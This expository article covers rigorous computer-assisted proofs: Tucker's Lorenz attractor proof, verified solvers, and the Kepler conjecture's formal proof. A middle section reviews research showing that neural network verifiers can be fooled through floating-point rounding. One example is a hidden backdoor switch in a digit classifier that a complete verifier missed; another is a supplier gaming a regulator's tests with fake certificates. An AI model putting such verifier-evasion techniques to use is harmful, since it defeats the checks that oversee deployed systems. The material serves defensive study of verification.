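The program encloses each set of points in a box with sides parallel to the axes, but the flow rotates the points. Suppose we turn a square with sides of length 1 by 45 degrees. The smallest such box around it has sides of length √2, or about 1.41. If we turn that box by another 45 degrees, the next box must have sides of length 2. After a full turn, the box has sides of length 16, although the original square is back where it started.

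Smaller steps make this worse. With one-degree steps, the box grows about 480-fold in a full turn. Numerical analysts call this growth the wrapping effect. Like the dependency problem, it would occur even in exact arithmetic. It can also widen interval bounds as they pass through the layers of a neural network.

Tucker's remedy was to have the program cut up any box that grew wider than a set limit and follow the pieces separately. In the 45-degree example, the upright box extends up to 0.5 beyond the tilted square. If we first cut the square into 100 smaller ones with sides of 0.1, their boxes together extend only 0.05 beyond it. The boxes overlap inside the square, which does no harm. Cutting again whenever the boxes grow too large keeps each new excess small, so the excesses no longer multiply.

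Subdivision works especially well for the Lorenz equations because they shrink volumes by a factor of almost a million per unit of time, so the pieces squeeze together into a thin strip along the attractor. A single large box could not show this contraction. Subdivision takes computing time, but the number of pieces stays finite because each has to complete only one loop.

### Stretching, and the problem at the origin

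A trajectory that stays in a region forever could still settle into a repeating cycle. To rule this out, Tucker had to show that nearby trajectories separate. The program gave each square a cone, which is a range of directions at least 5 degrees wide, and bounded how one loop changes a tiny displacement in any of those directions. It confirmed that the new displacement always lies in the cone of the square where the trajectory lands. The program could therefore track the stretching direction without finding it exactly.

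In the geometric model, every loop stretches displacements within the cones. Tucker was surprised to find regions where the real equations shrink them, with a computed factor of about 0.12 in the worst case. Trajectories reach the worst regions just after passing close to the origin, where the stretching is very strong, so the question was whether this stretching outweighs the shrinking.

A second program settled this by following trajectories that leave a strip around the line where the flow divides between the two wings. These trajectories returned to the strip within 31 loops, and by then displacements had grown by a factor of at least 2.79. A separate check covered trajectories that never leave the strip.

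The factor has to exceed 2 because the dividing line can cut a short segment of starting points in two. If the segment has more than doubled since the last cut, its longer piece is longer than the whole segment was before it grew. The longer pieces therefore keep growing until one is long enough to spread over the entire attractor.

Points exactly on the dividing line never return to the plane, because their trajectories converge to the origin, where all three rates of change are zero. Points near the line do return, but there is no upper limit on how long they take, so no fixed number of time steps can cover every case. Close to the origin, a trajectory's distance from the dividing surface grows roughly like e^(11.8t), so halving the initial distance delays its departure by about 0.06 time units.

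Tucker therefore stopped the step-by-step computation at a cube 0.2 wide around the origin and used formulas inside it. A change of coordinates makes the equations there almost exactly linear, and linear equations have explicit solutions. A trajectory that enters at distance d from the dividing surface leaves at a height roughly proportional to d^0.23, however small d is. The slope of this function grows without limit as d approaches 0, which explains the strong stretching. Proving that the change of coordinates works, with explicit error bounds, took more than half of Tucker's thesis. The computation ran for about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

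### Margins that absorb error

Interval arithmetic can prove that a number is greater than 2 if the interval is narrow enough, but it can almost never prove that a number equals 2, because an interval such as [1.9999, 2.0001] also contains other numbers. Tucker's proof therefore relies on conditions that hold by a wide margin, such as a stretching factor of 2.79 when any factor above 2 is enough. The proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing also uses intervals to check nonlinear inequalities.

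These margins also make the attractor robust, because a condition that holds with a margin still holds after a small enough change to the coefficients. Even the classical parameters require some tolerance, since 8/3 has no exact binary representation and the program has to use an interval in its place.

Tucker notes that if ρ increases slightly, the attractor appears to line up with the contracting directions at some points. The cone argument would then have no margin and would fail, and the attractor would no longer be robust. Because the method needs a margin, there are theorems it cannot prove, however much computing power is available.

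### Bugs and Immler's verified solver

Outward rounding does not protect against programming mistakes. Immler (2018) reports in *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* that Tucker found and fixed bugs in the first versions of the program. Immler adds that other supposedly rigorous solvers have also contained bugs, and that one used an optimisation based on faulty mathematics.

On the web page for *A Rigorous ODE solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, Tucker accepts that a program of this size is hard to verify and offers a smaller one as a sanity check. The smaller program fills each starting rectangle with points, follows them using a standard method without error bounds, and compares the results with the rigorous ones. In *A Numerical Study of the Lorenz and Lorenz-Stenflo Systems*, Ekola recalculated the same type of data with different methods. Such comparisons can expose a serious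 mistake, but a bound that is slightly too narrow could pass the sanity check if none of the sampled points falls outside it.

Fabian Immler wrote a new solver in Isabelle/HOL and formally proved that its results always enclose the true solutions. *A Verified Enclosure for the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2015) describes the first version, which checked that trajectories stay in the region but did not check stretching. That version also stopped near the origin without following trajectories out again. The computation still took about 7,000 processor hours.

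By 2018 the same check took about three hours, mainly because the solver split its sets less often. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, then used the improved solver to check the cones and stretching factors too. This took 132 processor hours, compared with about 30 for Tucker's program, although the two ran on different machines. Immler's solver uses affine arithmetic, which records how quantities depend on shared sources of uncertainty. Its sets can be tilted, so it can represent a rotated square without enclosing it in a larger upright box.

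Immler condensed the 7,258 lines of Tucker's output file into 400 entries, and the solver checked each entry instead of repeating the search for a region. The file therefore served as a certificate. Any region with suitable cones and stretching factors would have worked. Immler had to loosen some of the numerical bounds slightly because the two solvers' approximations differ, but the looser bounds passed every check.

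The formal proof covers only part of the theorem. Immler took Tucker's bounds for trajectories crossing the cube around the origin as an unproved assumption. The argument from the numerical bounds to a strange attractor is not formalised either. Only an unverified program confirmed that the stretching in the condensed file is strong enough. Readers also have to trust the compiler and the translation of the solver into runnable code. As with the four-colour theorem, the long computation was easier to formalise than some of the mathematics around it.

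### Approximate first, validate afterwards

Immler's check follows a common pattern in computer-assisted proofs, in which mathematicians find an approximate answer by any convenient method and then prove that a true answer lies nearby. *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians* (Tucker, 2005) introduces rigorous computation through finding roots of equations, where the idea is easy to see.

Suppose someone guesses that x² − 2 has a root near 1.4. At x = 1.4 the function equals −0.04, so it must rise by 0.04 to reach zero. For x from 1.3 to 1.5, its slope, 2x, is between 2.6 and 3. The function therefore reaches zero after x increases by between 0.04/3 and 0.04/2.6, which puts a root between 1.4133 and 1.4154.

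Barrio, Dena and Tucker, in *A database of rigorous and high-precision periodic orbits of the Lorenz model*, applied this pattern to periodic orbits, which are trajectories that repeat exactly. They calculated starting points to 1,000 digits, then proved that true periodic orbits exist within intervals of size 10^−100. The proved accuracy is much lower than the calculated accuracy, but more than enough to establish that the orbits exist.

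In 2022 Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou followed the same pattern for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They proved that a smooth flow inside a cylinder can develop a singularity in finite time, where its local rate of spin becomes infinite. They rescaled the equations so that a flow approaching the singularity would look almost steady, and computed an approximate steady profile. They then proved that an exact solution starting close to this profile stays close to it.

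A simplified inequality shows how such an argument works. Let E be the distance between the exact solution and the approximate profile, and suppose that

E′ ≤ −aE + bE² + ε.

Here a measures how quickly small deviations die out, b limits the nonlinear effects, and ε measures how far the profile is from solving the equations. With the made-up values a = 1, b = 10 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side at E = 0.05 is −0.015. E would be falling there, so it can never rise past 0.05. A less accurate profile, with ε = 0.03, would make the right-hand side positive, and the argument would fail. The hardest part of the real proof is establishing the damping that a represents.

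Neural networks can supply the approximate profile. For the same Euler problem, Yongji Wang and colleagues trained a network to reduce the error in how well its output satisfies the equations. In 2025 a team including researchers from Google DeepMind found profiles for related fluid equations, some with errors close to the limit of double precision.

A proof does not have to rely on the training, because the network only supplies a formula for a candidate solution. But the proof requires a bound on the formula's error everywhere, and training measures that error only at sampled points. Many of the 2025 profiles are also unstable, meaning that some small deviations from them grow, so the simplified argument above would not apply to them.

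## Verified networks and rounding: when the proof is about a different function

Tucker's theorem is about the exact Lorenz equations, so rounding affects only the computations in the proof, and outward rounding accounts for it. Neural networks are harder to certify because the deployed network also rounds, so a correct proof about the network in exact arithmetic may not apply to the deployed one.

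When a verifier declares a network robust, there are therefore three separate claims to check:

- The verifier's own arithmetic is right, so rounding has not corrupted its calculations.
- The resulting bounds hold for the ideal network.
- The bounds also hold for the deployed network, with its particular precision and order of operations.

Exact checking of certificates like Marabou's can establish the claims about the arithmetic and the ideal network, but not the claim about the deployed network.

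### When the verifier's own arithmetic fails

MIPVerify is a complete verifier that turns a network and a property into linear constraints, with variables that record whether each ReLU is active. It passes these to a general-purpose solver, which works in floating-point arithmetic. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network that exploits the solver's rounding errors. One of its neurons adds a huge number, the negative of that number, and 1. The exact sum is 1, but a solver that adds the 1 before the huge numbers cancel gets 0.

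The deployed network added the 1 last and got the right answer, so only the verifier was wrong. Zombori and colleagues paired each of 17 huge numbers, from 2^54 to 2^70, with 500 values of another parameter, and ran MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK as solvers. A counterexample existed for all 8,500 combinations, but MIPVerify reported that there was none, whichever solver it used.

They then used the same trick to add a hidden switch to a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier changes its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every test image, so ordinary testing never triggers the switch. But the robustness property allowed each pixel to change by 0.1, so MIPVerify should have reported an error for 100% of the test images. It reported errors for 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

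Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence in randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The huge numbers then no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is so much larger than 1 that losing the 1 makes no difference. About half the time this turns the switch off permanently. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images. For the original classifier, the same changes did not alter the verifier's result on any test image, which suggests that rounding in the solver had little effect there.

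However, the defence is designed for this one trick, and Zombori and colleagues expect others are possible. Running the solver at higher precision than the network would not solve the problem either, because an attacker could design a network whose behaviour depends on its own rounding errors, which the more precise solver would miss.

### False claims about ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard showed that MIPVerify can also give false results for networks that nobody has tampered with. They trained two small classifiers to be robust, one for digits and one for colour photographs. For each classifier, they picked 32 images that MIPVerify had certified as robust.

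They adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just verify it. They then had the verifier find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the label, and made random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 to the altered image's pixels, hoping that rounding errors would change the label.

They repeated this for five ways of computing the networks' convolutional layers in PyTorch, two on ordinary processors and three on GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the deployed network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. Of these images, 16 were digits and 66 were photographs. Winograd convolution, a GPU method that is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 cases.

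Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's ordinary claims are false. The experiment also doesn't separate rounding in Gurobi from rounding in the network, and either or both could make a claim fail.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses approximate bounds, did better on the same digits. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images and for none of the adjusted ones. Its loose bounds left an unintended safety margin. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network, they built one that CROWN wrongly declared robust, and they found counterexamples for all five ways of running that network.

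Jia and Rinard reject compensating for rounding errors by verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, such as 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999. They note that nobody has proved how much extra is enough, and that someone who controls the weights can make the errors larger.

### The order of addition

A verifier can account correctly for its own rounding and still give bounds that don't hold for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the ideal network's output, even though the verifier itself rounds. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce, even if the order of operations varies between runs. They proved that interval arithmetic and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

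The sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from the first section shows this. A verifier that computes 2^53 − 2^53 first and then adds 1 gets the interval [1, 1], which is the ideal network's exact output. A deployed network that adds from left to right in double precision outputs 0. If the property is that the output stays above 0.5, the verifier has correctly proved it for the ideal network, but the deployed network violates it.

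Using the deployed network's order would solve the problem in this example. Interval arithmetic from left to right gives [0, 2], which contains the deployed output. This works in general because rounding to nearest never gives a result below rounding down or above rounding up. The precision has to match as well. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, a double-precision verifier gets [1, 1] in any order, but a single-precision network that adds from left to right outputs 0.

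Often nobody knows the order of additions in advance, because software splits long sums across parallel processors, and the split can depend on the hardware or change between runs. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a network layer may add thousands, so a verifier cannot try every order. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness. Using networks built to behave differently in particular hardware or software environments, they tested several well-known verifiers and fooled all of them.

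### Adding rounding to a robustness certificate

A verifier doesn't need to try every order of operations if it can bound the rounding error for all of them at once. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for a simple kind of robustness check.

The check uses the predicted label's lead, which is its score minus a rival label's score. Moving the image by a distance d changes the lead by at most L·d, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the lead. The image is robust at radius ε if its lead over every rival is greater than L·ε. For example, with a lead of 5, L = 10 and ε = 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 3, so it stays at 2 or more. Distance is Euclidean, so ε limits the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel.

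L usually overestimates how fast the lead changes, but this slack does not always cover rounding. Murray tested an earlier certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of soundness for the ideal network. He found 30 counterexamples for each of three single-precision classifiers, one for digits, one for clothing and one for objects in colour photographs.

But these counterexamples were at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, while the standard radii for the three classifiers are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. Murray searched the certified test images for a false certificate at those standard radii and found none. Rounding matters more at lower precision. In a 16-bit format, the counterexamples appeared at radii from about 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3.

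Murray then altered the classifiers by adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. The ideal network hardly changes, but the deployed network now adds very large numbers, and their rounding errors remain after the numbers cancel. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the earlier certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. Murray's search found that 24 of those certificates were false. It also found 204 false certificates for clothing (2.5%) and 370 for photographs (7.9%). There may be more, since the search was not exhaustive.

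Increasing L cannot fix this. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the ideal network's constant and adds a correction for rounding. Let E₀ bound the difference between the ideal and deployed leads at the original image, and let E₁ bound it at every image within ε. The corrected condition is

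deployed lead at the original image > L·ε + E₀ + E₁.

The ideal network's lead at the original image could be lower than the deployed network's by up to E₀. Moving to another image within ε can lower the lead by at most L·ε, and going back from the ideal network to the deployed one can lower it by at most E₁. If E₀ and E₁ were both 0.4 in the example above, the deployed network's lead would still be at least 5 − 3 − 0.8 = 1.2.

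To find E₀ and E₁, Murray uses a standard bound on rounding errors in sums of products. If u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, the error in adding n products in any order is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for results close to zero. In the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, for example, the absolute values add up to about 2^54 and the two additions contribute a factor of about 2^−52, so a similar bound puts the result of every order within about 4 of the true answer, 1. The bound is this wide because it depends on the size of the numbers added, not on whether they cancel.

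The program applies the bound one layer at a time. Each layer can magnify the error in its input, by a factor that depends on the layer's weights, and adds rounding errors of its own. A separate check confirms that no number becomes too large for the format.

This table shows the share of test inputs certified in single precision. The measured version also runs each network in double precision on the original input, which replaces some of the worst-case estimates with tighter ones. HIGGS contains particle-physics data, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

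| Test set | Ideal network | Worst-case correction | Measured correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The rounding correction causes a far larger loss for photographs than for the other sets. The correction grows with the size of the input, while L·ε grows with the radius. The input is about 207 times as large as the radius for photographs and 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST characters. On average, the correction is 1.09 times L·ε for photographs and 0.08 times for the characters. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the photograph network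 and loses only about one percentage point.

Since Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test photographs at this radius, most of the 27-point loss probably comes from the loose error bound. In 16-bit arithmetic, the bound is so loose that the method certified nothing. With 3,072 input values and u = 2^−11, n·u is 1.5, so the error bound for the first layer can exceed the sum of the absolute values of its products. In double precision, the correction causes no loss.

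The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches had exposed. Its arithmetic is exact except when it bounds how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. It does that in double precision and tracks the rounding error. For the photograph classifier, this took 19.5 seconds, instead of tens of hours with exact fractions.

Murray proved the theorems in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a correctness proof. The formal proof covers only sums computed in sequential order, although the textbook bound behind it holds for any order. The theorem also assumes that every operation rounds separately to the nearest representable number and keeps very small results. TensorFlow replaces very small single-precision results with zero, so Murray ran the networks with different software. A pen-and-paper extension of the theory covers this behaviour.

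### Randomised smoothing

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate before the network has computed anything. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, say 100,000, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the label's true share of noisy copies is at least p, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p). A normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Because p is estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%.

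The argument depends on two nearby images having overlapping sets of noisy copies. If they do, a classifier that gives nearly all copies of one image the same label must also give that label to many copies of the other. But when a computer adds noise to a pixel, it rounds the result, and the remaining digits can reveal the pixel's original value.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example with a single pixel. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result exactly equals the input. It would always output 1 in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic it outputs 1 for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 and only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies the label 1 within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, but the input 0, which is only about 0.82 away, gets the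 label 0.

The problem is worse for images with thousands of pixels. For σ = 1 and all but the darkest pixels, Voráček and Hein found a brightness change of at most 2/255 that left fewer than 99% of the original pixel's noisy values possible. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values. If half of them are changed this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the altered photograph is below 0.99^1,536, or about 1 in 5 million.

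Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier that smoothing certifies at radius 3 on 1,000 test photographs, even though each photograph has a counterexample within distance 1. They also repaired the method for inputs limited to a fixed set of values, such as image pixels. The repaired version assumes only a fair coin as its source of randomness and runs in essentially the same time. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to those from the unsound version, so there is little reason to keep using the unsound version on images.

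### Who chose the network

Rounding seems to have little practical effect on ordinary single-precision networks at the radii that researchers normally test. Murray's search found no false certificates there, Zombori and colleagues' small weight changes did not affect the verifier's results, and repairing randomised smoothing barely changed its certificates. Jia and Rinard's attack needed images that the verifier could only just certify. For a network trained in good faith, bugs in the verifier are a bigger risk than rounding.

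Average error rates on networks that weren't built to fool the verifier are irrelevant if the supplier wants the network to pass, because the supplier can look for the rare network on which the verifier fails. Voráček and Hein imagine a company that knows a regulator's test images and submits a classifier with fake certificates for exactly those images. They compare this with the diesel scandal, in which car makers detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. A regulator would need a proof that covers the deployed network, or at least control over how it runs.

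### Ways to close the gap

Outward rounding inside the constraint solver would have prevented the false results that Zombori and colleagues obtained. Jia and Rinard consider it more practical than solving the constraints in exact fractions, which they expect to be too slow. But outward rounding alone makes the result valid only for the ideal network. To cover the deployed network, the verifier must also widen its constraints to allow for that network's rounding, by an amount that depends on the implementation. For instance, a bound for ordinary sums in any order does not cover Winograd convolution, which uses different multiplications and additions.

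Worst-case bounds over all orders, like Murray's, suit trained networks that people want to run on different machines. They work well for modest networks in single precision, but the results depend heavily on the method. ERAN, another verifier that allows for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of Murray's five image classifiers in its standard single-precision mode. Neither Murray's tool nor ERAN could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which limits this approach for networks that run at low precision to save time and memory.

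If the order of operations is fixed, the verifier doesn't need to cover every possible order. It can follow the same order at the same precision, and its intervals will contain the deployed output. A proof assistant could also include the rounding rules in its definition of the network. But *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries designed to give identical results every time reduce performance and take engineering effort. It proposes a protocol for checking that a remote machine ran a network correctly, which accepts small differences in the output so that the machine can keep its faster code. A robustness proof for one fixed order would also apply only to that implementation, so changing the hardware or updating the software could require a new proof.

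Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because adding whole numbers gives the same answer in any order, as long as no result is too large for the format. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses whole multiples of a small unit, has the same advantage. Jia and Rinard point out that floating-point hardware can also produce exact results if the values are restricted in a similar way. For example, if all weights and values passed between layers are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the hardware's error is less than 1/512, rounding its answer to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact sum.

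The ideal and deployed networks are then the same function, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for rounding. But someone has to design and train the network for this arithmetic, and in 2020 Jia and Rinard found much less research on training and verifying such networks than on ordinary ones. For a new safety-critical system, where the designers choose both the network and the hardware, designing for this arithmetic is probably a better use of effort than bounding the rounding error afterwards.

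## The Kepler conjecture: exhausted referees and a formal proof

The proof of the Kepler conjecture depends on thousands of cases and on rounded arithmetic, so it combines the main worries about the proofs of the four-colour theorem (missing cases) and the Lorenz attractor (rounding). Its twelve referees gave up before they could certify it. One of its authors then led an eleven-year project to produce a formal proof.

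Johannes Kepler wrote in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more tightly than a grocer's pyramid of oranges extended forever in every direction. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%, and some others are equally tight. Thomas Hales and his former student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

### From infinitely many balls to three computations

The proof first reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbours. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of this step that is easy to state. Every ball has radius 1, so any two centres are at least 2 apart. Each neighbour whose centre is at a distance d of at most 2.52 from the centre of the chosen ball contributes (2.52 − d)/0.52, which is 1 if the balls touch and 0 if d is 2.52. The claim is that these contributions never add up to more than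 12. In the grocer's pyramid the total is exactly 12, because each ball touches 12 others and the next nearest centres are about 2.83 away.

Together with some inequalities about volumes, this claim implies the conjecture. The rest of the proof rules out counterexamples to the claim, and it relies on three computations:

- **Listing graphs.** Any counterexample would give a planar graph with a node for each neighbour. The graph would have to meet a long list of conditions, which Hales calls tameness. A program lists every tame graph, and the 1998 list had 5,128 entries.
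- **Eliminating graphs.** For each graph, the distances and angles in a counterexample would have to satisfy certain inequalities. Linear programs show that they cannot all hold.
- **Proving nonlinear inequalities.** Other parts of the proof rely on nearly a thousand inequalities containing square roots and arctangents. They have up to six variables, because a tetrahedron has six edges. Interval arithmetic proves them.

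Most of the conditions on a graph are nonlinear, so the proof replaces each nonlinear quantity with a new variable. For example, suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which cannot all hold. Dropping the condition y = x² can only add solutions, so if the linear version has none, neither does the original. When the linear version does have a solution, the proof splits the problem into cases. Marabou handles ReLUs in the same way.

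### Years of refereeing

Hales and Ferguson submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, where the editor Robert MacPherson assigned it to twelve referees. Most journals use one to three. Gábor Fejes Tóth, whose father László had first suggested using computers on the problem, led the referees. They did much of the work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

The referees reconstructed the thinking behind each step, studied the logic of the code and ran consistency checks. Rerunning the programs would not have shown that the programs did what the proof needed, and the 3 gigabytes of code and data were far too much to read. The manuscript made the work harder because it was a set of separate papers whose notation and definitions varied slightly, and the authors had declined to spend another year rewriting it.

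In 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees had found no errors and were 99% certain that the proof was correct. MacPherson told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify it, "because they have run out of energy". In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2022) recalls that the review dragged on "until the referees became exhausted and quit".

A geometry journal published the full proof in 2006 with a foreword by its editors, which Hales, Harrison and colleagues quote in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The referees found every specific assertion they checked in detail to be "essentially correct", but the proof contained so many inequalities with "little internal structure" that it was "hard for humans to check every step reliably".

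The 99% figure was therefore an expert judgement based on a sample of the proof. Sampling would probably expose careless work but could easily miss one rare mistake.

The *Annals* published a shorter version in 2005. Its editors had planned to add a note saying that parts of the paper had been impossible to check, but according to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, the published version has no such note.

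The editors of the Annals of Mathematics adopted a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, which still appears on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a proof in the usual way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against error. The editors' examples are interval arithmetic for rounding, readable code and consistency checks for programming mistakes, and repeated calculations for hardware faults. Authors must also supply their code and its output for the journal's website.

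These precautions are sensible, but Hales and Ferguson had already taken several of them. They used interval arithmetic and wrote separate implementations to compare results. A referee who follows the policy can conclude that the authors were careful, which is roughly what the twelve referees concluded. To confirm the result, a referee would need a certificate or a formal proof, which the policy doesn't require.

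The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) similarly requires authors to state where they used a computer and to provide properly commented code. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* now also require authors to declare any use of AI, and make human authors fully responsible for correctness.

### Redesigning the proof so that a computer could check it

Hales launched Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, in January 2003 "in an effort to bypass the referees". The team finished in August 2014, after about 20 person-years of work. The proof scripts run to about 500,000 lines, most of them for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of a few hundred lines.

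The 1998 programs were a bad starting point. Hales's part had more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's had 137,000, although much of that was copied code. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem used fewer than 3,000 lines. Computers in the 1990s could barely manage the calculations, so Hales and Ferguson had optimised the code heavily, often without comments explaining how.

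Rounding made the programs still harder to check. Hales's code switched the processor's rounding mode in at least 400 places to round outward. Each switch affects every floating-point operation until the next switch, so nobody could check a line of arithmetic without knowing which mode the processor was in at that point.

The written argument was also a problem because it relied on cutting space into complicated pieces around each ball. As Hales spelled out the details for formalisation, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to cut up space. Hales rebuilt the proof around it, which made the text much shorter but required more computation. The list of tame graphs, which had 2,771 entries after the team removed duplicates and graphs that weren't tame, grew to 18,762. To produce the longer list, the program had to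 go through about 2 billion graphs instead of about 20 million.

Robertson and colleagues had made the same trade in their proof of the four-colour theorem, accepting a longer list of configurations to avoid an intricate argument. This makes sense whenever a computer will do the checking, because more cases add only machine time, while a complicated argument takes months of human work to formalise. In the 1998 proof, Hales and Ferguson had done as much as they could by hand before turning to computers. In the new version, Hales handed many laborious lemmas to the computer.

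Hales also borrowed hypermaps from Gonthier so that the formal proof could describe planar graphs without pictures. To keep the book and the formal proof aligned as both changed, he gave each lemma a permanent, random seven-letter code.

### Checking the list of graphs

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalised the enumeration in Isabelle/HOL rather than HOL Light. They rewrote Hales's Java program as mathematical functions and proved that its output includes every tame graph. Isabelle then ran the functions, which took a few hours, and confirmed that every graph they produced matched one on the list.

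The program discards a graph only when it is certain that no tame graph can come from it. This leaves some graphs that aren't tame, but they do no harm because the linear programs have to eliminate them anyway. Leaving out a tame graph, however, could hide a counterexample. Bauer and Nipkow also replaced some original rules for discarding graphs with weaker ones, which were easier to prove safe but left more graphs to process.

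They kept the original's awkward definition of a planar graph as any graph that Hales's old drawing algorithm can produce. Hales later had to prove in HOL Light that this algorithm produces every graph the geometry requires, and found it a very unpleasant job. He concluded that one should never "verify code that has not been written with verification in mind". Trained networks are a hard case by this standard because nobody writes their weights.

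### Checking the linear programs

HOL Light did not have to trust the linear solver, because the solver's multipliers serve as a certificate, as they do in Marabou. Hales and colleagues illustrate the method with the inequalities x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0. First they replace the irrational numbers with decimals, rounded so that no solution is lost:

- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6

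Multiplying the upper inequality by 0.704 and adding the lower one gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. Since x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, the left-hand side is at least 8.52, so the inequalities have no solution. HOL Light scales all the decimals up to whole numbers, so its own arithmetic involves no rounding.

For about half of the graphs, one linear program was not enough, so the team split the problem into cases, which brought the total to 43,078 linear programs. HOL Light can check them all in about 15 hours on one computer. That excludes the time to find the multipliers, which the team computed once and saved in files.

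### Checking the nonlinear inequalities

The nonlinear inequalities took far more computation. Plain interval arithmetic would have needed an enormous number of subdivisions because of the dependency problem. For example, x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2, but interval arithmetic can't prove this without subdividing the range. Over the full range, arctan x lies between about 0.785 and 1.108, so subtracting the intervals shows only that the difference is between about −0.11 and 1.22.

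Both the 1998 programs and the formal proof use Taylor approximation, which starts from the middle of the interval. At x = 1.5 the function is about 0.517 and its slope is about 0.693. The slope changes at a rate of at most 0.5, and no point of the interval is more than 0.5 from the middle. The function therefore differs from its middle value by at most

0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.409.

It is never below 0.108, which proves the claim without any subdivision. If a slope keeps the same sign throughout a box, the program only has to check one side of the box, which removes a variable.

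A few of the inequalities become equalities at one corner of their box. As in Tucker's proof, interval arithmetic cannot prove an inequality that has no margin. The team calculated the value at the corner exactly, used the signs of the partial derivatives to show that the function decreases away from the corner nearby, and used interval arithmetic for the rest of the box.

Alexey Solovyev wrote the program that turned these arguments into HOL Light proofs. A fast, untrusted search first decides how to subdivide each box and how many digits to keep. HOL Light then repeats the calculation, proving every arithmetic operation as a theorem instead of using the processor's floating-point unit. Solovyev had to optimise this heavily, for instance by building large addition and multiplication tables inside HOL Light.

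The team split the boxes into pieces to share the work among many processors, which gave more than 23,000 inequalities. Proving them took about 5,000 processor hours in the summer of 2014. A second run at Radboud University took 9,370 processor hours and gave identical results. Hales's own version of the calculation, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, took about 10 hours.

### Mistakes in the original

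The most serious mistake was in the written part of the 1998 proof. One argument relied on sliding a group of balls into a simpler position without changing the group's shape, but it did not rule out that another ball might block the way. Hales and his co-authors needed about 13 pages to show that this never happens. They noticed the gap while writing out the proof in more detail, before any proof assistant had processed that part.

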